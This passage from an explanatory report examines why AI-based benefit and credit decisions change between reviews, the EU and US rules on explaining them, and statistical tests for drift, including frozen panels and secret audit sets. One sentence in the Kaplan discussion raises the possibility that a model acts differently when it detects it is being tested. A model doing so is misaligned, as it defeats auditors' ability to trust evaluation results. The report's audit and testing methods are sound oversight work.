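A model is even less able to explain a change. The version that refuses Amina in September has no access to how an earlier version weighed her file in March. If the agency shows it both verdicts and asks what changed, it will probably cite some difference in the file, even if the cause was the new version or randomness in the model's output.

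A stated reason is still a useful lead because the agency can test it. If the model's stated reason is a gap in Amina's medical records, staff can fill the gap, run the file through each version of the model several times, and see whether the verdict changes.

### A refused phone contract

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect people legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

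In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what that information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked the agency for an explanation, it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court found this response inadequate in 2019, but more than five years later CK was still trying to get a proper answer.

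The EU court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. In a case like CK's, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the explanation involves trade secrets or other people's data, the company must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

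The court also held that CK's right to an explanation would cover the difference between her two conflicting results. Amina could argue that her approval and refusal also conflict, and that she can't effectively contest the refusal without knowing why it differs from the approval. This is a good argument, because the court based the right to an explanation on people's need to contest decisions. But CK's conflict was between what the agency told her and what it told the phone company. The court didn't consider a reassessment, and it didn't require companies to keep their old models.

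The method the court suggested could even mislead Amina. Telling her that she would have qualified with a slightly lower income might be true of the new model, but it would suggest that her income had gone up. She could instead ask for an explanation after every decision and compare the explanations, but few people ask why they were approved.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could apply even if an official signed Amina's refusal. The systems it covers are listed in Annex III and include the credit and benefits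 systems mentioned earlier.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed most of the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, in which the delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), except for one paragraph about guidelines. Articles 72 and 86 are in Chapter IX, so they kept their original date.

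| Articles | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 19 and 26 | Systems must log events automatically, and the organisations that control the logs must keep them for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Developers must monitor how a system performs throughout its life | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Organisations must explain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |

The legal text doesn't make clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The rules that define a high-risk system are among the postponed articles, so an agency could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until December 2027. Amina could reply that the legislators chose which sections to delay and did not delay Article 86.

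Even once Article 86 clearly applies, it requires an explanation only of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". If an agency revokes Amina's benefit, she could argue that its reason for abandoning the earlier approval is one of those elements. But the agency could also satisfy the ordinary meaning of the words by explaining only why she doesn't qualify now. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so fully automated decisions will often fall under the GDPR instead.

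The duty to keep logs is a weak basis for explaining why a decision changed. If an agency reviews people once a year and deletes its logs after six months, the logs from one review will be gone by the next. The Act also doesn't require a benefits system's logs to contain everything needed to score a person again. Developers must describe how a version of the system relates to earlier ones in their technical documentation, but that is for regulators.

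Article 72, whose original wording Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires developers to collect and analyse data on whether a system still meets the Act's requirements. A developer could find a high rate of churn this way. However, most of the requirements it must check don't apply until December 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives September 2027 as the deadline for official guidance on monitoring plans. Amina also has no right under Article 72 to see the results.

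### Credit notices in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give the specific principal reasons for an *adverse action* or tell the person how to get them. Adverse actions include refusing credit, closing an account and worsening an existing customer's terms, but not changes that affect substantially all accounts of the same type. Closing Nadia's credit line would normally count. Telling her only that her score was too low would not be specific enough.

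The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. It suggests finding the reasons by comparing the person's points for each factor with the average among all applicants, or among those who only just passed. Both methods compare Nadia with other people, not with her own result last year. Her notice could therefore give "card balances" as a reason and comply without mentioning the new model, which caused 32.5 of the 45 points. Lenders must generally keep the information they used in a consumer's case for 25 months, which is long enough to cover an annual review, but this doesn't require them to keep a working model.

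In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including some on these notices, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). One was a 2022 circular that, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault, told lenders they must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. Another dealt with the use of the bureau's sample forms. The withdrawn document most relevant to reassessment was an advisory opinion on unfavourable changes to existing credit. Lawyers at Troutman connected it with lawsuits over the notices card companies gave after cutting credit limits or closing accounts, though one of the lawyers thought the opinion itself had mattered little.

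The withdrawals did not change Regulation B, because such guidance is generally not binding, but the bureau also announced that it was reducing its enforcement. In April 2026 it amended the regulation. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes, which concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes, not the content of notices. In May, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the bureau issued a new circular that again holds lenders responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons when they use complex algorithms.

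Colorado is going further by requiring banks, from January 2027, to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has also adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. The law may therefore also protect people who already have a loan. A list of data would help Nadia find another customer's debt in her file, but she wouldn't learn from it that the bank would have accepted the same data last year.

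### Rules that ask what changed

None of these general rules expressly requires an institution to explain why its decision changed. The GDPR comes closest because of the court's ruling on CK's two results, but applying that ruling to two decisions made months apart would extend it. Courts have sometimes gone further, as when the judge in Sheri Lederman's case counted the unexplained fall in her score against the state.

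Some narrower rules do require a comparison with the past, as the Social Security standard does. A federal rule called Regulation Z also generally requires American credit card companies to explain an increase in a customer's interest rate by giving up to four main reasons, in order of importance.

The official commentary on Regulation Z lets companies describe those reasons in general terms. If a customer's credit score has dropped by 100 points, the company need only cite "a decline in your credit score", and if its own borrowing costs have risen, it can cite market conditions. These descriptions distinguish a change in the customer from a change in the market, but not from a change in the scoring model. If the bank had raised Nadia's interest rate instead of closing her credit line, it could have cited a decline in her score, and she would reasonably have assumed that she had caused the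 whole decline.

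## How can a deployed system's consistency over time be tested?

Customers like Nadia can rarely tell whether a decision changed because they did or because the bank's model did. The bank can find out by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the decision changes. In the earlier notation, a decision depends on the current facts (x), the stored record (m), chance (e) and the model in use (h). The first four tests in the table each isolate one influence, the fifth lets them all interact, and the sixth follows real people.

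| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun identical files | Files, model version and settings | Time of the run | More changed decisions than a limit set in advance |
| Replay a frozen panel | Files | Model version | More changed decisions than reruns produce, without a good reason |
| Shuffle the evidence | Documents and their dates | The order in which the model reads them | More changed decisions than reruns in one order produce |
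| Swap the history | Current facts | Earlier verdicts and saved notes | A changed decision, unless an announced rule gives the old verdict weight |
| Simulate several years | The person's circumstances | Repeated reviews, updates and the system's own records | People gain or lose a status without cause |
| Follow up advice | The advice | Time and model version | A refusal for someone who completed the steps in time |

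An institution should set its limits before it runs the tests, because afterwards it could declare any result acceptable.

### Rerunning identical files

Amina's agency can begin by running the same files through the same version of the system twice. If the model is a fixed formula, a single changed decision is a failure. Language models sometimes give different decisions on the same file, as the retest rates reported earlier show, so the agency needs to limit how many decisions may change, such as one file in 200. It should also spread the reruns over several days, since two requests sent a minute apart may run under unusually similar conditions.

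Suppose the agency reruns 300 files and no decision changes. If the true rate of change were 1 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of this result (0.99^300). By the *rule of three*, when an event has not happened in n independent trials, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. If the agency has 200,000 claimants, 1 percent is 2,000 people. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 files without a change. The files must be a random sample, and six rewordings of one claimant's file don't count as six independent trials.

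For systems that produce scores, the *reliable change index* gives the size a change must reach before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. Psychologists use it for patients who fill in the same questionnaire before and after treatment. It requires the standard deviation of scores across people and their reliability, which is the share of the variance that reflects real differences between people. If the bank's scores have a standard deviation of 50 and a reliability of 0.9:

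noise in one score = 50 × √(1 − 0.9) = 15.8 points

noise in the difference between two scores = √2 × 15.8 = 22.4 points

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × 22.4 = about 44 points

Nadia's fall of 45 points just passes. A fall of 30 might be noise, but it would be enough to close the credit line of someone who started at 620. The index doesn't show whether the person or the model caused a change, and it assumes that everyone's scores are equally noisy. The bank should estimate reliability from scores taken a few days apart with freshly collected data. Running a fixed formula twice on the same file would give a perfect reliability of 1, because the rerun repeats any errors in the data.

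### Replaying a frozen panel

A *frozen panel* is a fixed set of case files that an agency runs through every version of its system. For example, the agency might run a panel of 2,000 files through a new version before launch.

| | New version approves | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version approves | 1,140 | 60 |
| Old version refuses | 40 | 760 |

Approvals fall from 1,200 to 1,180, or by one percentage point, but 100 files get a different answer, so churn is 5 percent. A manager who saw only the totals might accept the update without noticing those changes.

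To check whether the new version is really stricter, the agency can use McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores every file whose decision stayed the same. If the new version is neither stricter nor more lenient, the changes should go in each direction about equally often, like coin tosses. With b changes one way and c the other:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

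A statistic at least this large would occur by chance about 4.6 percent of the time, just under the conventional limit of 5 percent. Calculating the coin-toss odds exactly gives 5.7 percent, just over the limit. The evidence of extra strictness is therefore borderline.

McNemar's test does not measure churn. If the new version turned 500 approvals into refusals and 500 refusals into approvals, the statistic would be 0, even though half the panel's decisions had changed.

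To estimate how much of the churn is due to chance, the agency can rerun the old version on the same files. If 30 files change, retest disagreement is 1.5 percent, so the churn exceeds the noise by 3.5 percentage points, or roughly 2.4 to 4.6 points allowing for sampling error. The agency should rerun the new version too, in case it is noisier than the old one.

This subtraction gives the size of the excess but doesn't show which files make it up. To find them, the agency could run each of the 100 changed files through both versions ten times. If the old version approves a file every time and the new version never does, the update clearly changed the result. If one version approves it six times and the other four, chance may explain the change. Staff can then review the clear cases without knowing which version gave which answer, and sort them into fixes and breaks.

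An average can also hide differences in how often decisions change for different groups. If 200 of the 2,000 files concern mental illness and 30 of the 60 lost approvals are among them, 15 percent of those claimants lose an approval, compared with 1.7 percent of everyone else. The agency may want to include extra files near the threshold, where most reversals occur, but it should report the results for those files separately because they would inflate the overall rate.

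### How small a change would the agency miss?

Finding no change is weak evidence of consistency if the test could hardly have detected one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, designed a test that measures shifts in a model's tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests or declining power it doesn't need, and gives the precision of its results.

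Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, where any apparent drift must be noise. On questions about self-interest, this comparison wrongly indicated drift for 2 of the 40 model set-ups, about what a 5 percent error rate would produce. Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by training two small open models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers, and checked how much of that drift the test detected. When a comparison found no drift, Kaplan also calculated how large a drift it could have missed.

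Such a test will detect a shift of 2.8 standard errors four times out of five. For the agency's panel, the standard error of the change in the approval rate is about 0.5 points, so the smallest shift the test would detect that often is 1.4 points. The agency would miss a true shift of one point about half the time. It would need four times as many files to halve the 1.4-point limit.

Test results also depend on the model's settings. After training in which 75 percent of the advice was harmful, one model's answers about self-interest shifted by 1.2 points when it reasoned before answering, which was too little to detect. With reasoning switched off, they shifted by 30 points. An agency that turns reasoning off to save money needs to run its panel again, even though the model is the same.

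Kaplan used only two models and caused the drift deliberately, so the results don't show how much commercial models drift. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but couldn't rule it out. The agency can lower the risk by making its panel files look like ordinary claims and submitting them among the day's real ones.

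### Shuffling evidence and swapping histories

To test order independence, the agency gives the model the same dated documents in different orders. Five letters can be arranged in 120 orders, but ten random orders are enough to reveal a strong effect.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) shows why the shuffling should happen within a single day. Vasilyev had five chatbot set-ups score 40 past government actions and 15 imaginary reforms twice a day for 30 days. The order of the items stayed the same within each day but changed overnight. For every set-up, scores differed more between consecutive days than within a day. Vasilyev thinks the new order is the most likely reason, but acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the order from the effect of a day passing.

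To test verdict independence, the agency makes three copies of Amina's September file. One records an approval in March, one records a refusal in March, and one has no earlier decision. The medical evidence is the same in all three, so the system should reach the same decision for each.

If the institution has announced a buffer zone, the old verdict may affect the new one, but only as much as the rule allows. For example, a lender might require 600 points from newcomers but let existing customers keep their status down to 580. Switching the person's recorded status between newcomer and existing customer should then change the decision only for scores of at least 580 but below 600. If it changes the decision for someone at 640, the system has failed the test.

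The rest of the record has to match the swapped verdict. If a clerk changes "approved" to "refused" but leaves six monthly payments on the record, the model may react to the contradiction rather than to the changed verdict. Old verdicts can also remain in written notes, such as a letter that begins "As you do not qualify". With a chatbot, a tester can set up two accounts that differ only in their saved memories and ask both the same questions.

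### Simulating several years

Some faults build up too slowly for a single replay to reveal. The agency could create 1,000 artificial claimants whose health and income never change, and put them through 24 monthly reviews. After each review, it would add the decision and any notes to the claimant's record, and it would install model updates on the same schedule as in the real system.

Suppose an agency simulates repeated reviews of people who receive support, and 90 of them lose it at some point. The agency then repeats the simulation but deletes the old verdicts after every review, and only 20 lose their support. Most of the losses in the first simulation therefore came from the stored verdicts.

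Another version of the test uses pairs of identical people. The tester approves one member of each pair at the start, refuses the other, and lets the system make every later decision. If earlier decisions don't influence later ones, the system should soon approve both members about equally often. The system in which borrowers' scores drifted from 4 points apart to 64 would fail this test.

Any such simulation depends on assumptions about how a refusal affects someone's life. The tester should therefore run it several times, assuming in turn no effect, a moderate effect and a large effect. If the pairs drift apart even in the run that assumes no effect, the cause must be in the system or its records.

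### Did the advice work?

A lender that gives advice should log the steps it recommended, the date and the model version. It can then check whether people who completed the steps in time got their loans. The check should exclude anyone covered by a published exception, such as fraud.

The success rate depends on whom the lender counts. Suppose 300 people complete the steps, 240 of them reapply and 216 get a loan. The lender could report a success rate of 90 percent, but this leaves out the 60 people who completed the steps but didn't reapply. If the current model would accept 30 of those 60, the rate for everyone who completed the steps is 82 percent.

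The lender can find many broken promises before an update goes live. For each person with unexpired advice, it creates the file that person would have after completing the steps, then scores it with the new model. Leila's file would have scored 98, and the lender could have decided to honour its advice before she finished saving. The benchmarks for robust advice described earlier work similarly but use artificial updates. This check can't account for a rent increase or a lost job, so the lender still needs to follow what happens to real applicants.

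### A constant answer is perfectly stable

A program that approves every claim passes all six tests. An institution should therefore report stability, accuracy, and how often the system responds correctly to a real change.

The agency can measure the response to real changes by altering one fact in each of 200 panel files so that the correct decision changes, for example by raising Amina's income above the limit. A second set with irrelevant changes, such as a new address, would show whether the system also reacts to those. The table compares three invented systems.

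| System | Churn after an update | Correct decisions on the panel | Real changes handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Simple formula | 1% | 78% | 55% |
| Language model | 5% | 88% | 90% |

An agency that ranked the three systems by churn alone would pick the worst one. Choosing between the other two is harder, and depends on how many of the language model's changes are mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do. The agency also needs an independent way to establish the correct decisions, such as a thorough review by experienced staff. If it treated the old model's verdicts as correct, it would reward the new model for repeating the old one's mistakes.

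The same caution applies to Vasilyev's chatbots, which mostly gave steady judgments over the month. Vasilyev points out that models trained on similar data may make the same errors, and that the study's questions have no answer key.

### When another company runs the model

Amina's agency may not control the model it uses. Many organisations rent a language model from a provider and send it cases over the internet, specifying the model by name. The provider can change the model, or the filters and hidden instructions around it, while keeping the same name.

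*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, but it got better at questions that required several steps of research. The weaker GPT-3.5 improved on the prime number task.

That study compared two versions with known dates. Vasilyev found three changes during a single month in 2026 that users could hardly have noticed:

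- Mistral's chatbot became less confident and gave milder scores, and its comments grew to about three times their former length or more. Users saw little more than a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one.
- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later cutoff date for its knowledge than usual. On those days, it also wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less beneficial.
- On five days, Claude Opus 5 scored far more of the government actions as having no lasting effect. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released the next version of Opus.

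Vasilyev found these changes in the data afterwards, may have missed smaller ones, and doesn't know what caused the Opus episode. Still, waiting a month usually changed a judgment less than switching to another company's chatbot did.

A model can also change in one respect and stay the same in another. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about moral dilemmas in June and again in August, using a model name that Anthropic documents as a fixed version. The effect of answer-option order roughly halved, from 0.18 to 0.09 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The effect of asking whether the model "approves" or "opposes" stayed at 0.273, so an auditor who tracked only that measure would have reported no drift.

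Huang's estimate of the fall is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons found a change in the same direction. Huang couldn't identify the cause. Anthropic says that it doesn't change the model behind a given name, but that changes to the systems around it can produce minor differences.

Test results can also depend on whether the system is tested on the web or through its programming interface (API), which software developers use. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports tests of xAI's Grok 4 on a pseudoscientific text in October 2025. Grok's average score on the web rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks, without any documented change of version, while its average through the API stayed at 24.8. A test through the API alone would have missed a change that affected ordinary users.

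A system can appear to change even when its provider hasn't changed it. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o as a judge and found a strong effect in May that had disappeared in June. Liu attributed this to an unannounced update, but a fault at the intermediary Liu used to access the model could explain the results equally well. Each result came from only eight runs, and the effect was back on 27 June. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Liu repeated the test through OpenAI's official interface.

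The tester's own set-up can also change the result. In *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026), rebuilding the test set-up under the same model name shifted the result by about as much as the effect under study. The agency should therefore freeze its instructions, its settings and the software that reads the answers, along with the files. It can avoid the provider's changes by running an *open-weight* model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download, on its own computers. As *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out, a downloaded version is fixed by definition, but changes in hardware or software can still affect its answers.

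### When does an audit expire?

Audit rules often rely on a system staying the same for a while. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether such evidence stays valid that long.

Facchini had language models decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. The audit tested four models in September 2025. By the following September, the providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 requests again, word for word.

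The model's preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its preference for founders with French names had disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, which counted the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of requests, as the independent units. The results barely changed when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary variation.

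However, as Facchini acknowledges, one repeat is weak evidence of what ordinary variation looks like. There is also no record of which model produced the 2025 answers, so the study can't show why the behaviour changed. And Facchini developed the main hypotheses about the change after collecting the data, so the result is less convincing than a successful prediction would be.

All 16 runs, across five providers, favoured founders from elite universities, but the form of the bias changed between DeepSeek's 2025 model and its successor. The 2025 model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. The successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap in funding rates between the two groups grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement, so Amina's agency should track both who gets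 approved and how much support they get.

Providers control when such changes happen. Facchini found that the notice they promised before retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, the provider's general policy was six months and it gave three, though OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8. It announced this in a changelog, so a customer who read only the model's answers would not have seen the announcement.

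Facchini therefore wants a new audit whenever a provider announces a retirement or a redirect, or the technical fingerprint attached to an answer changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose that a large shift in a model's abilities or refusals should require a full re-evaluation, a drift in its answers to fixed prompts should require updated documentation, and a new filter or set of hidden instructions should require disclosure. They offer their thresholds only as examples.

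The agency can't rely on announcements alone, since nobody announced several of the changes described above. It could run a small random sample of its panel every day, and run the full panel if the results shift. It would need a strict threshold for raising an alarm, because if each daily check had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, staff would get about 18 a year and would soon start to ignore the alarms. At 0.1 percent, they would get about one every three years, but they would take longer to notice a small change.

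### Testing from the outside

Anyone can test a public chatbot's consistency by asking it the same questions every day, shuffling their order, and comparing accounts with different memories. Vasilyev's study required only ordinary accounts. Researchers can detect a change this way but usually can't identify the cause. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models through an API and found that none lets an outsider confirm that the model answering is the one in the company's published safety evaluation. Only one of the two researchers scored the companies, while the other checked the evidence, so a second scorer might have judged some details differently.

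Such a check is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the version is identical. But terms of service can discourage outside tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking directly or ban competitive uses in terms broad enough to cover it. They propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

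Lenders and benefits agencies are harder to test from outside. Inventing applicants may be fraud, and repeated applications can affect a real person's record. Volunteers could instead pool the decisions and explanations they have received and, in the EU, request the data behind them. If 20 people with unchanged circumstances show that the same lender accepted them one year and refused them the next, the lender should explain why. But their cases can't show how common such reversals are, because people who have had one are more likely to volunteer. Only the institution, or an auditor with access to its system, can rerun a file on an old model or remove a stored verdict.

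### Who should hold the panel?

A developer who has the panel can train the next model on it, deliberately or by accident. The new version would then repeat the old decisions on those 2,000 files, and the test would show low churn even though many decisions on other files had changed.

An outside auditor or regulator should therefore keep most of the files secret. The agency could have 500 for its own daily checks, while the auditor keeps the other 1,500 and tests the system on them before each launch. If the auditor divides the files at random, the two sets should show similar churn. Churn of 1 percent on the agency's files and 6 percent on the auditor's would suggest that the developer had fitted the model to the files it could see.

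The test files are harder to keep secret with a hosted model, because the provider receives every file the auditor sends. The contract should forbid the provider from keeping the files or training on them. Since the files describe real people, the auditor should also remove names and other identifying details that don't affect the decision.

The panel will also become outdated as new illnesses, jobs and benefit rules appear. The auditor could replace a fifth of it every year, which would limit the damage from any leak as well. The auditor must run the new files through the old version of the system before the agency switches it off, or there will be no earlier decisions to compare them with. Abraham and Bucknall similarly suggest rotating test sets and giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones, but warn that companies could still tune their models to the tests.

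Feedback can leak the panel too. If the auditor tells the developer which secret files got different decisions, the developer can adjust the model until those decisions change back. The auditor should report totals and breakdowns by group, and retire from the panel any file it uses as an example.
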